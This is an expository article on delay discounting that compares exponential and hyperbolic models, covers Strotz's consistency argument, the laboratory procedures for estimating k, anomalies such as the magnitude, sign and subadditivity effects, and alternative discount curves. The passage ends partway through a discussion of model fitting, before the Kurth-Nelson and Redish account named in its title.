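# Delay discounting: exponential and hyperbolic models, and the Kurth-Nelson and Redish account

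## What is delay discounting, and how do the exponential and hyperbolic models differ?

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the delay before receiving it grows. Offered $100 today or $100 in a year, most people take the money today, and many would accept much less than $100 to avoid the wait. Rats and pigeons discount delayed food similarly, but over seconds rather than years. Economists study the effect because saving, borrowing and schooling all involve a loss at one time and a gain at another. Psychologists also use it to study impulsiveness, and have found that people dependent on drugs tend to discount more steeply than others.

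"Delay discounting" describes a behaviour, whatever its cause, because an experimenter sees the choice but not the motive. It has the same broad sense as "time discounting" in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the economic literature by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002). They use that term for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and "time preference" for the narrower case of wanting satisfaction now more than the same satisfaction later. Someone who takes $90 now instead of $100 later, only because the $100 might never arrive, shows time discounting but not time preference.

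Laboratory studies mostly offer a choice between a small reward soon (the smaller-sooner option) and a large one later (the larger-later option). *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) describes an animal version, in which a rat can press one lever for one food pellet immediately or another for two pellets after three seconds. By changing the amounts and delays, the experimenter can look for the indifference point, the immediate amount that the chooser values as much as a given delayed reward. If someone has no preference between $50 now and $100 in ten days, their indifference point is $50, and the delayed $100 has kept half its value. Repeating this at other delays gives the discount function, which is the fraction of a reward's value that remains at each delay. The function starts at 1 with no delay and falls as the delay grows, and the exponential and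 hyperbolic models differ in how it falls.

### The two formulas

Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same proportion in every unit of time:

V = A × γ^D

A is the amount of the reward, D the delay and V the present value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of value that remains after each unit of time, so discounting works like compound interest in reverse. With γ = 0.9 per day, $100 is worth $90 at a delay of one day, $81 at two days and $72.90 at three.

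Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply at first and more slowly later:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The parameter k sets the steepness, and a higher k means more impatience. It has a handy reading: a reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k, so a chooser with k = 0.1 per day halves the value of anything ten days away. (Both formulas, as written here, treat value as proportional to dollars. Economists normally discount the satisfaction that the money buys, which need not rise in step with the amount.)

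The models differ in their proportional rate of discounting, which is the share of its current value that a reward loses per unit of extra delay. This rate is −(dV/dD)/V. In the exponential model it is −ln γ, which is the same at every delay. In the hyperbolic model, dV/dD is −Ak/(1 + kD)², so the rate is k/(1 + kD), which starts at k and falls towards zero as the delay grows.

The table shows how the value of $100 falls with delay under a hyperbolic model with k = 0.1 per day and under an exponential model that gives the same value at ten days (γ^10 = 0.5, so γ is about 0.933).

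| Delay in days | Exponential value | Exponential rate per day | Hyperbolic value | Hyperbolic rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | 6.9% | $100.00 | 10.0% |
| 5 | $70.71 | 6.9% | $66.67 | 6.7% |
| 10 | $50.00 | 6.9% | $50.00 | 5.0% |
| 20 | $25.00 | 6.9% | $33.33 | 3.3% |
| 30 | $12.50 | 6.9% | $25.00 | 2.5% |
| 60 | $1.56 | 6.9% | $14.29 | 1.4% |

The exponential model halves the value of the $100 every ten days. In the hyperbolic model, the first halving takes ten days, the second another twenty and the third another forty. The hyperbolic chooser therefore values the $100 less than the exponential chooser does at delays under ten days, and more after that. At sixty days, the hyperbolic value is about nine times the exponential one. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein, in *Intertemporal choice* (2007), describe the same pattern as more impatience over short-run tradeoffs than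 over long-run ones.

### A choice between $60 and $100

A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1 prefers $60 now to $100 in ten days, because the delayed $100 is worth 100/(1 + 1) = $50. If both rewards are delayed by another twenty days, the $60 is worth 60/(1 + 2) = $20 and the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 3) = $25, so the chooser prefers the $100. The preference reverses even though the rewards are still ten days and $40 apart.

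On day 0, the chooser plans to pass up the $60 on day 20 and wait for the $100 on day 30. On day 15, both rewards have a discounted value of $40. After that, the $60 has the higher discounted value, and if k stays the same, the chooser abandons the plan without having learned anything new. This switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as both get closer by the same amount of time is called a preference reversal.

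The exponential chooser compares $60 with $50 in the first case and $15 with $12.50 in the second. The same option is worth more both times, by the same ratio of 1.2 to 1, because an extra delay of s days multiplies both values by γ^s, which cancels in the ratio.

Hyperbolic discounting does not reverse every preference. If the smaller reward were $40, the $100 would have the higher value even when the $40 was available immediately ($50 against $40), and it would still have the higher value if both rewards were further away. A reversal requires a smaller reward that is preferred when it is close. In that case hyperbolic discounting guarantees a reversal, because as both rewards move further away, the ratio of the larger reward's value to the smaller's rises towards the ratio of their amounts, and the larger reward eventually becomes the preferred one.

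### How a constant rate became the standard

Early economists used several factors to explain how much people care about the future. John Rae, a Scottish economist writing in 1834, argued that concern for one's heirs and habits of self-restraint encourage saving, while the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasures discourage it. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later added that people don't fully imagine what they will want. According to Frederick and colleagues, Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937) combined all of these factors into one number, the discount rate.

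Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility, the economists' term for satisfaction, rather than to write about time, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He proposed giving a person a sum of money at the start of a period, letting the unspent money earn interest, and observing how the person spent it over time. An economist could work out from this pattern how satisfaction changes with income, but only by knowing how the person discounts later satisfaction. Samuelson therefore assumed a constant discount rate, giving simplicity as his reason. He also suggested finding this rate by experiment. It equals the interest rate at which the person spends evenly over the whole period, because interest then exactly offsets discounting.

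Samuelson did not present the model as a description of how people behave or as an ideal. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a discounted sum of this sort, which is an objection to the whole model and not only to the constant rate. He also disavowed any link between his measure of utility and welfare. Economists adopted the model almost at once anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its likeness to the compound interest formula, not to any evidence that it was true. The model could also handle many periods easily, whereas Irving Fisher's diagrams of choice over time were hard to extend beyond two. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from a set of plausible-looking axioms, which added to its prestige, though he did not claim that it was psychologically realistic either.

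### Plans that hold

Robert Strotz gave a better argument for the constant rate. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he imagined a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and chooses the best way to spread it out. He asked whether the person, reconsidering later, would stick to the original plan if tastes and circumstances had turned out exactly as expected.

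The plan that is best today generally does not stay best, because the discount function weights a date by its distance from the present, and that distance shrinks every day. Strotz distinguished this from giving extra weight to a particular date. If he values champagne more on 26 September because it is his birthday, that extra weight stays the same as the day approaches, so it gives him no reason to change his plan.

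Exponential discounting is the one exception. For a plan to hold, the relative weight of two dates must stay the same as both draw nearer, so the discount function F(D) must satisfy F(D + s)/F(s) = F(D)/F(0) for every D and s. Since F(0) is 1, F(D + s) = F(D) × F(s). For example, the share of value left after fifteen days must equal the share left after ten multiplied by the share left after five. Among smoothly falling curves, only γ^D has this property. A constant rate is therefore necessary and sufficient for consistent plans, and Strotz called it the "harmony case". In his example, a person decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. Under a constant rate, the two years have the same relative importance when 1957 arrives, so the person makes the same division again. Samuelson had already noticed that his spender would never want to revise the plan, as Fievet points out,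 but he treated it as a minor remark. The rate must also stay the same from one date to the next. A person who discounts at a constant 5 per cent this year and a constant 10 per cent next year will still change plans.

One common argument for calling consistency rational is that inconsistency costs money. Suppose the hyperbolic chooser above holds a claim to $60 on day 20. On day 0 that claim is worth $20 and a claim to $100 on day 30 is worth $25, so the chooser will pay $4 to swap. On day 20 the $60 is worth $60 and the $100 only $50, so the chooser will pay, say, $9 to swap back. The chooser ends up with the original $60 but has paid $13 in fees. An exponential chooser can't lose money this way, because the ranking of the two claims never changes.

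The argument works only against people who do not foresee the second swap. Strotz found nothing "patently irrational" in being at odds with oneself over time, but he thought a rational person must take the conflict into account. People can do this by binding themselves in advance, which he called precommitment, or by choosing only among plans they will actually carry out. Strotz himself took his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. He called people who do neither spendthrifts. He also supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn to discount at a constant rate through upbringing, though he had no experiments to support this.

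Consistency is separate from patience. An exponential chooser with γ = 0.5 per day values $100 in ten days at about ten cents. That person would take a quarter today over the $100, and would make the same choice however far off both rewards were. The hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.1, who values the same $100 at $50, is far more patient but cannot keep to a plan. Strotz acknowledged in a footnote that his spendthrift might behave more conservatively than a consistent planner with a low enough discount factor. Anyone who thinks that people should not neglect the future at all needs a stronger standard than consistency. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, quotes one from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who held that future pleasures and pains should move us as strongly as present ones, allowing only for their uncertainty, which means γ = 1 in the exponential formula.

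### Where the hyperbola came from

The hyperbolic formula came from animal experiments. In the 1960s the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues found that animals with two continuing sources of food divide their effort between them in proportion to the size and rate of the rewards, and in inverse proportion to the delays. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who ran experiments on pigeons, applied this finding to a single choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward. If value is inversely proportional to delay, the value curve is a hyperbola, and preferences should reverse. In a 1975 article, Ainslie proposed the function 1/D and brought together theories of impulse control from several fields. According to his later summary in *Annotated Bibliography*, he also noted there that some of their remedies amounted to precommitment, an idea Strotz had reached through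 economics. Berns and colleagues call Ainslie's research the first serious challenge to the standard economic model. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) later reported the predicted reversal in pigeons in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*.

Under the function 1/D, a reward with no delay would have infinite value. Adding 1 to the denominator fixes this. Frederick and colleagues credit the resulting formula to Herrnstein (1981) and James Mazur (1987). Mazur's work with pigeons gave the formula its best early support. He adjusted the delay to a large food reward until a bird was indifferent between that reward and a small one, then repeated this for different delays to the small reward.

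The models predict different lines when the large reward's delay at indifference is plotted against the small reward's delay. If the large reward is three times the small one, the exponential gives a line with a slope of 1, because each extra second of delay to one reward must be matched by an extra second of delay to the other. Ainslie's original function, 1/D, gives a line through the origin with a slope of 3. Mazur's formula, which adds 1 to the denominator, also gives a slope of 3, but the line starts above the origin, at 2/k, because a bird will wait some time for the larger reward even when the small one is immediate. Mazur's pigeons produced lines with slopes above 1 that started above the origin, which counts against both the exponential and Ainslie's function. Psychologists usually use "hyperbolic discounting" to mean Mazur's formula, while economists often use it more loosely for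 any discount rate that declines with delay.

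## How is discounting measured, and what patterns appear?

The main procedures for finding an indifference point differ in what they change and what they hold constant.

### Three procedures

In the adjusting-delay task that Mazur used with pigeons, only the delay to the large reward changes. In a version with starlings, from *Developmental telomere attrition predicts impulsive decision-making in adult starlings*, each bird could have one pellet after one second or five pellets after a longer delay. In two trials of each four-trial block, only one option was available, so the bird had to experience it, and in the other two the bird chose freely. Under the usual rule for this task, the delay to the large reward gets longer if the bird chose that reward in both free trials, shorter if it chose the small one in both, and stays the same if it chose each once. After many blocks, the delay settles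 around a value at which the bird is indifferent between the two rewards.

That delay gives k. If the starling is indifferent when the five pellets are x seconds away, then 1/(1 + k) = 5/(1 + kx), so k = 4/(x − 5). A bird that is indifferent at 25 seconds has a k of 0.2 per second. Under this model x must be more than five seconds, because even an extremely impatient hyperbolic chooser will wait five times as long for five times the food.

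With people, researchers more often use an adjusting-amount task, which holds the delayed reward constant and changes the immediate one. In *Evaluating Future Thinking Priming Effects on Delay Discounting Among Young Adult Drinkers*, the delayed reward was always a hypothetical $8,000. Participants first chose between that sum in a month and $4,000 now. If they chose to wait, the immediate offer rose to $6,000, and if they took the $4,000, it fell to $2,000. Each later change was half the size of the one before. Someone who values the delayed $8,000 at $5,300 would see immediate offers of $4,000, $6,000, $5,000, $5,500, $5,250 and so on, and after eight choices the experimenter would know the indifference point to within about $31. Participants then repeated the task with delays of six months, one year, two years and four years.

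This method is quick, but it can't correct for mistakes. If the same person carelessly takes the $4,000 at the first choice, every later offer is below $4,000, so the estimate can never reach $5,300.

In Kirby, Petry and Bickel's 1999 questionnaire, everyone answers the same 27 questions, each offering a sum today or a larger sum later. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023), in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, count it among the most commonly used sets of choices. The immediate sums run from $11 to $80, the delayed ones from $25 to $85, and the delays from 7 to 186 days. The questions form three sets of nine, with small, medium and large delayed rewards. Each question has a k at which a hyperbolic chooser would be indifferent, so the point where someone switches from taking the immediate sum to waiting gives a rough estimate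 of their k.

One question offers $24 today or $35 in 29 days. A hyperbolic chooser is indifferent between them if k is (35/24 − 1)/29, or 0.016 per day. Another question offers $14 today or $25 in 19 days, and the chooser is indifferent if k is 0.041. A person who takes the $24 but waits for the $25 therefore has a k between 0.016 and 0.041, and the usual estimate is the geometric mean, about 0.026. The estimate can't be much more precise because only nine steps cover the whole range from very patient to very impatient people.

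### From indifference points to k

Suppose a person values $100 in 30 days the same as $60 now. Under the hyperbolic formula, 60 = 100/(1 + 30k), so k = (100/60 − 1)/30 = 0.022 per day. Under the exponential formula, 60 = 100 × γ^30, so γ is 0.983 and the discount rate, −ln γ, is 0.017 per day.

Both models can fit a single indifference point exactly, so experimenters measure indifference points at several delays and fit k to all of them, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. In *Assessing the utility of a novel cortical marker of delay discounting*, adolescents gave seven indifference points for $100, at delays from six hours to five years. Most people have a small k and a few have a very large one, so researchers usually analyse the logarithm of k.

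The same fit works for animals. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, rats' indifference points fell as the delay rose from 0 to 16 seconds, and the fitted hyperbola had a k of about 0.08 per second. At that rate a reward loses half its value in about 12 seconds, compared with 45 days for the person above. This difference doesn't show that rats are hundreds of thousands of times more impatient than people, because the rats sat through every delay before they ate, whereas a person who chooses money in 30 days can do other things in the meantime.

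### Inconsistent choices

Real people also contradict themselves. Someone might take $55 now over $100 in 30 days, and ten minutes later turn down $58. No value of k fits both choices. Ballard and colleagues, like many other researchers, deal with this by assuming that choices are partly random. The probability of choosing the larger-later option is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(V_LL − V_SS)))

V_LL and V_SS are the discounted values of the larger-later and smaller-sooner options, and σ measures how consistently the person picks the more valuable one. A person who values the delayed $100 at $60 and has a σ of 0.2 per dollar waits half the time when offered $60 now, 73% of the time when offered $55, and 98% when offered $40. The researcher finds the k and σ that make the person's actual choices most probable, which separates impatience from erratic answering. The researcher learns little about k from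 a lopsided choice, because nearly everyone answers it the same way.

In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) also use how long each choice takes. In their main model, a chooser gathers evidence until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, so choices between options of similar value tend to be slow. Without response times, this model reduces to the logistic formula above. They fitted it to 100 choices from each participant in an earlier experiment and predicted another 40, with an average error of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and raised the estimated discount factors, which means that these participants were more patient than their choices alone suggested.

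### Area under the curve

Every estimate of k assumes the hyperbolic formula. To avoid assuming any curve, a researcher can plot the indifference points as fractions of the delayed reward, rescale the delays so that the longest equals 1, join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* explains that an area of 1 means delay has no effect on value, and an area near 0 means extreme impatience.

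If $100 is worth $60 at 30 days, $45 at 60 days and $30 at 120 days, the three strips have areas of 0.20, 0.13 and 0.19, and the total is 0.52. If the experimenter also asks about a one-year delay and the person values the $100 at $15, the total falls to 0.32, though the person hasn't changed. Areas are therefore comparable only between people who faced the same delays. An area also doesn't capture the shape of the curve, so it can't show whether someone discounts exponentially or hyperbolically.

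### Real and hypothetical money

Animals in these experiments receive real food, but people often choose between hypothetical sums, because few laboratories can promise a participant $8,000 in four years. Studies that use real money typically pay out one choice, picked at random, and are limited to smaller sums and shorter delays.

In 2002, Matthew Johnson and Warren Bickel gave the same people choices with real and hypothetical money and found no systematic difference. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues used only hypothetical sums in *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), citing substantial evidence that such choices resemble real ones and correlate with behaviour outside the laboratory. This evidence is good enough to justify using hypothetical money to compare groups or conditions, but it is weaker support for a figure from an $8,000 question, because studies comparing real and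 hypothetical choices mostly involve sums that experimenters can afford.

Real payments have a problem of their own, which is that a participant may doubt that the later payment will ever arrive and take the cash for that reason. (Some researchers avoid money altogether and ask people when they would rather do a piece of work.)

### How reliable is k?

Many studies treat k as a trait, and compare it between patients and healthy volunteers or correlate it with brain activity. *Can delay discounting deliver on the promise of RDoC?* (Lempert, Steinglass and colleagues, 2018), a review for psychiatrists, describes the methods for measuring discounting as rigorous and reproducible. (RDoC is a programme of the US National Institute of Mental Health that studies dimensions of behaviour across psychiatric illnesses.) The review reports unusually shallow discounting in anorexia nervosa, the opposite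 of the pattern in addiction.

Ballard and colleagues are much less confident. They fitted 11 models of choice over time, including the exponential and the hyperbolic, to data from three existing experiments. They then simulated participants with known parameters answering the same questions, and checked whether fitting the model to the answers recovered those parameters. For each model and experiment, they used 100 combinations of parameters and simulated 100 sets of answers for each combination.

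The results depended heavily on the questions. With Kirby's 27 questions, the true and estimated parameters of the exponential and hyperbolic models correlated at only 0.33 to 0.51. In the second experiment, participants chose between $100 now and every combination of 20 larger amounts ($120 to $500) and 19 delays (2 to 38 months), 380 questions in all, and the correlations rose to 0.85 to 0.98. The third experiment had 300 questions, but the experimenters had tailored them to each participant to bring out particular effects, and the fits could not recover k. Many participants gave the same answer at least 85% of the time in much of this experiment, so their choices contained little information.

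Participants in the third experiment answered three separate sets of 100 questions, so Ballard and colleagues could also estimate each person's parameters three times. Only five, seven or nine of the 37 parameters across the 11 models showed a clear correlation, depending on which two sets were compared. Estimates of the hyperbolic k correlated between two of the sets, but neither set's estimates correlated clearly with those from the third, in which the amounts varied. Ballard and colleagues caution that estimates this noisy would correlate poorly even if the underlying trait were perfectly stable.

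Imprecise estimates of k are compatible with the finding that people who answer the same questionnaire twice tend to get similar scores. A person can give the same 27 answers a year later, and those answers may still provide only a rough estimate of k. Random error also matters less for the average of a large group than for one person, so a reported difference between heroin users and other people can be real even when each person's estimate is rough. Ballard and colleagues nevertheless urge "extreme caution" with estimates from Kirby's questions and recommend that researchers first run this kind of simulation on their own design. Pooling information across participants can also help.

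### Rates that fall with delay

The best-known pattern comes from a questionnaire by Richard Thaler, in *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (1981). He asked people what amount of money in one month, one year or ten years would be as attractive as $15 now. This method, in which people name an amount instead of choosing between two, is called matching. The table shows the median answers, with the annual exponential rate and the hyperbolic k that each implies.

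| Delay | Median answer | Exponential rate per year | k per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% | 4.0 |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% | 2.3 |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% | 0.57 |

An exponential discounter would have the same rate in every row. The fall is even sharper if we calculate the rate separately for each stretch of time. Going from $50 at one year to $100 at ten years implies only 7.7% a year. Collins describes another version of the question in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, with delays of three months, one year and three years. The median answers were $30, $60 and $100, which imply rates of 277%, 139% and 63%.

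The hyperbola does better than the exponential because its discount rate falls with delay, but it doesn't fit these answers either. If a single k fit them, the last column would be constant, but it falls by a factor of seven. The matching method may be part of the reason, because the amounts rise with the delays and people discount large amounts less steeply than small ones.

Discount rates also seem to fall mostly within the first year. Published studies with longer time horizons tend to find lower rates, but Collins notes that this relationship disappears without the studies that have horizons of a year or less.

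Another possible explanation doesn't involve hyperbolic discounting. An extra dollar matters less to someone who has more to spend, so students who expect to be better off later will ask for a large future sum to match $15 now, even if they give the future full weight. Noor (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Standard Model*, calculated how much better off they would have to expect to be. He assumed no discounting and used a standard formula for satisfaction, u(c) = (1 − e^(−ac))/a, in which a larger a means that the value of extra money falls faster.

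With a = 0.124, the lowest of a set of estimates from US consumption data, people would have to expect just $0.70 more to spend per month after one month, and $1.40 more after one year and after ten, to give Thaler's answers. For the same three delays, the increases would have to be $26, $104 and $151 with a = 0.01, and $90, $371 and $571 with a = 0.0031, an estimate from people's choices of car insurance.

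The smallest of these figures are less impressive than they look. When a is 0.124, the first $15 provides 84% of all the extra satisfaction that any sum could provide, and it's hard to believe that anyone's enjoyment of money runs out so quickly. The insurance figures are more believable for a student who expects to have a salary in ten years, though an extra $90 a month is a lot to expect within a single month. Noor acknowledges that some studies find values of a that are low enough to require drastic changes in spending, but he does have some direct evidence that expectations matter. The psychologists Gal Zauberman and John Lynch asked 76 undergraduates to compare their spare money now with their spare money in a month, on a scale from 1 (much more now) to 10 (much more in a month), and the average answer was 7.0.

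Noor's calculation also assumes that people spend the reward as soon as they receive it. If they could save and borrow freely, they would value every delayed sum at the market interest rate, and their answers would look exponential. His argument doesn't prove that the students were exponential discounters, but it does mean that their answers to Thaler can't rule this out unless the researcher also knows how much money they expected to have.

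### Large amounts, small amounts and losses

People discount large amounts less steeply than small ones, which researchers call the magnitude effect. Thaler's respondents were indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 now and $350 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year. The implied annual rates are 139%, 34% and 29%.

The hyperbola can't produce this magnitude effect with one k, because the fraction of value left after a delay doesn't depend on the amount. Thaler's three answers need k values of 3, 0.4 and 0.33 per year. The exponential formula has the same limitation. In the random-choice formula, multiplying both amounts by ten does make a person's choices more consistent, because it also multiplies the difference between their values by ten. But this only strengthens the preference the person already had, and doesn't turn someone who prefers the smaller-sooner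 reward into someone who waits.

The third experiment in Ballard and colleagues' analysis always set the larger-later amount at twice the smaller-sooner one. Participants became more willing to wait as both amounts rose. Only three of the 11 models reproduced this, one of them less well than the others. In the simplest of the three, a delay subtracts a fixed amount of value rather than a fixed share. If a certain wait always reduces value by $20, then $20 after the wait is worth nothing, and $10 now is better. But $100 after the same wait is worth $80, which is more than $50 now.

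People tend to discount losses at lower rates than gains, a pattern called the sign effect. Thaler also asked people to imagine a traffic ticket and say how much they would pay if they could put it off for three months, a year or three years. The implied discount rates were much lower than for gains. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* gives a plainer example, in which almost everyone would rather receive $5 today than in a year, but some people would also rather lose $5 today than in a year.

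With any positive k, the present value of a debt shrinks as the debt moves further off, so a hyperbolic chooser should always put off a payment if its size stays the same. Someone who prefers to pay the same amount today needs a k below zero. Even when the amounts differ, no single k fits someone who would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year and would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. The first choice requires a k above 0.1 per year, and the second requires a k below 0.1.

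Studying only gains gives a one-sided picture of how patient people are. *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices* notes that estimates from gains imply far more impatience than market interest rates do, while the few studies of pure losses have found much more patience.

Researchers can make the hyperbola fit by estimating separate values of k for each person's small gains, large gains and losses. But then k is no longer a single measure of a person's patience, and it must be reported with the amount and sign of the outcomes used to estimate it.

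### Splitting the interval

Every delay in Thaler's questions started from the present, so a longer delay was also a longer interval. The answers therefore can't show whether the discount rate falls because the outcomes are further away or because the interval is longer. The psychologist Daniel Read separated the two in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001) by measuring discounting over a 24-month interval and over the three eight-month intervals that make it up.

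Suppose people kept 80% of a reward's value over each of three consecutive eight-month intervals. Over the whole 24 months, they should then keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Read found that people discounted less over the undivided 24 months than over the three parts combined, as if they had kept, say, 60%. This pattern is called subadditivity. The discount rates for the three eight-month intervals were about the same, so there was no sign that people became more patient as the interval moved further into the future. All three of his experiments gave the same result.

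Subadditive discounting is a bigger problem for the hyperbola than the magnitude effect is, because no choice of k can account for it. With a discount function F, the share of value kept over the first eight months is F(8)/F(0), over the next eight F(16)/F(8), and over the last eight F(24)/F(16). The product of these shares is always F(24)/F(0), the share kept over the whole interval, whatever the shape of F. So no discount function that depends only on delay can describe subadditive discounting.

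Subadditivity could also explain Thaler's falling rates. If people discount short intervals more heavily per unit of time than long ones, the rate over one month will look higher than the rate over ten years, even if distance from the present makes no difference. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found strong evidence of subadditivity when people stated matching amounts, as Thaler's respondents had. They also found weak evidence that patience increases with distance from the present, but suggested that subadditivity alone might account for all their results.

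Discounting is not always subadditive. Ballard and colleagues note that as intervals get shorter or amounts larger, some experiments find the opposite, with more discounting over a whole interval than over its parts. Only one of their 11 models, which compares differences in amount with differences in delay, can produce both results.

### Sixty-one countries

Most of these experiments used students or volunteers in rich Western countries. Ruggeri and colleagues tested 13,629 people in 61 countries, which hold about 76% of the world's population. Participants first chose between roughly 10% of their country's average monthly household income now and 110% of that sum in a year. For Americans, this meant $500 or $550. If they took the money now, the later sum rose to $600 and then $750. If they preferred to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Participants then made the same choices about payments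 instead of gains, and then about gains ten times as large. Further questions tested five anomalies: the magnitude effect, the sign effect, subadditivity, a preference that changes when both rewards move a year further away, and a preference that changes when the same choice is described as speeding up a reward or payment instead of delaying it.

Each participant got a score from 0, for always choosing the patient option, to 19, for never choosing it. The average was 10.3, and country averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in scores, and the rest was among people within the same country. People in richer countries had lower scores, and people in more unequal countries had higher ones. A person's own income relative to the local median didn't predict the score.

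All five anomalies appeared in every country, but each in a minority of people. The sign effect was the most common, both overall, at 40.1% of participants, and in 49 of the 61 countries. The magnitude effect appeared in 13.8%. Subadditivity appeared in 10.7%, from 2.7% in Lebanon to 20.7% in New Zealand, though the test for it was stricter. Overall, 54% of participants showed at least one anomaly and 33% showed more than one.

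The remaining 46% are not necessarily exponential discounters. An anomaly shows up only if a person's answer changes from one question to another, and someone impatient enough to take the money now every time never gives an inconsistent answer. High inflation had this effect, with much steeper discounting of gains but fewer anomalies of every kind except the sign effect, probably because people whose money was losing value wanted it at once.

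## Which mathematical curve fits people's choices best?

Many curves besides the hyperbola have a discount rate that falls with delay, so a falling rate alone doesn't show that the hyperbola fits best. *Survey of time preference, delay discounting models* (Doyle, 2013) describes more than twenty models from psychology and economics, most of which belong to a few families. The table gives the main ones as the share of a reward's value left after a delay D.

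| Model | Share of value left | Simpler model it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^D | none |
| Mazur's hyperbola | 1/(1 + kD) | none |
| Myerson-Green | 1/(1 + kD)^s | Mazur's, if s = 1 |
| Rachlin | 1/(1 + kD^s) | Mazur's, if s = 1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if D = 0, otherwise β × δ^D | exponential, if β = 1 |
| Constant sensitivity | e^(−(aD)^b) | exponential, if b = 1 |
| Double exponential | w × δ₁^D + (1 − w) × δ₂^D | exponential, if w = 1 |

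### What the extra parameters do

Mazur's hyperbola has only one adjustable parameter, k, and its predicted reward values tend to be too high at short delays and too low at long ones. The Myerson-Green and Rachlin versions add an exponent, s, to correct this. An s below 1, combined with a larger k, makes the curve drop faster at first and flatten more later.

A single indifference point isn't enough to estimate both k and s. On average, participants in *When immediate losses are followed by delayed gains* valued $80 in a month the same as $69 now. Mazur's formula fits this with a k of 0.0053 per day, and the Myerson-Green formula with s = 0.5 fits it equally well with a k of 0.0115. The two curves differ only at other delays, such as a year, when a reward keeps 34% of its value under Mazur's formula and 44% under the Myerson-Green formula.

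Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of any delayed reward by a constant, β, and then discounts it exponentially, with δ in the role of γ. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the model in 1968 for a problem in social planning, and David Laibson applied it to individual behaviour in 1997. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.999 per day, $100 is worth $69.93 tomorrow and $67.93 in 30 days, so β accounts for nearly all of the loss. Economists like the model because it adds a bias towards the present but is otherwise as simple as exponential discounting.

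Jane Ebert and Drazen Prelec's constant-sensitivity function (2007) has one parameter for impatience, a, and another for sensitivity to time, b. Value falls to 37% of its immediate level at a delay of 1/a, whatever b is, and b sets the shape of the fall. When b is far below 1, people discount nearly all future rewards by about the same amount. When b is far above 1, value barely falls until the delay approaches 1/a, then drops sharply. Mazur's hyperbola and the Myerson-Green version can't produce this plateau because they always fall fastest at the start, but Rachlin's can if s is above 1.

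The double exponential adds a steep exponential to a shallow one, with w as the weight on the steep one. The steep part soon dies away, so the overall rate falls towards the shallow rate. (With a suitable spread of many exponentials, the average is exactly a hyperbola.)

Several of these curves amount to ordinary discounting over a distorted sense of time. If perceived time grows with the logarithm of real time, as ln(1 + kD), then exponential discounting at a rate s gives e^(−s × ln(1 + kD)), which is the Myerson-Green formula. If perceived time grows as a power of real time, exponential discounting gives constant sensitivity, and hyperbolic discounting gives Rachlin's formula. Psychologists have long used both laws for sensations such as brightness and loudness. Doyle cites a review of a century of experiments on time perception in which the power was about 0.9, which is only a mild distortion.

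### How close the curves run

The next table starts from a Mazur hyperbola with k = 0.01 per day. The exponential matches the hyperbola at 180 days. The other two curves each have two parameters, so they can match the hyperbola at both 30 and 180 days.

| Delay in days | Hyperbola | Exponential | Quasi-hyperbolic | Constant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 96% | 87% | 92% |
| 30 | 77% | 84% | 77% | 77% |
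| 90 | 53% | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| 180 | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 365 | 22% | 12% | 14% | 17% |

For a reward of $100, the hyperbola and the exponential differ by $7 at a delay of 30 days and by about $9 at a year. The hyperbola and the constant sensitivity curve differ by at most about $2 at delays between a week and six months. If someone's answers vary by $5 or $10 from one question to the next, we can't tell from a handful of indifference points which curve produced them.

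The range of delays matters as much as precision. In an experiment that stops at 42 days, an exponential that matches the same hyperbola at that delay stays within 1.3 percentage points of it throughout. Telling the curves apart requires both very short and very long delays, and many questions near each person's indifference point. The differences are easier to see in people who discount steeply, because every curve is nearly flat for someone very patient.

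### How a flexible curve can win by fitting noise

A model that contains a simpler one can never fit the same data worse, because one value of its extra parameter gives the simpler model. In practice it nearly always fits better, because the extra parameter lets the curve follow some of the scatter in a person's answers. Answers to new questions will scatter differently, so this improvement disappears.

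Many comparisons have relied on R², the share of the variation in indifference points that a curve accounts for. R² does not penalize a curve for flexibility, and it also depends on how impatient the person is. It measures how much better the curve fits than a flat line, and a very patient person's indifference points already lie almost on a flat line.

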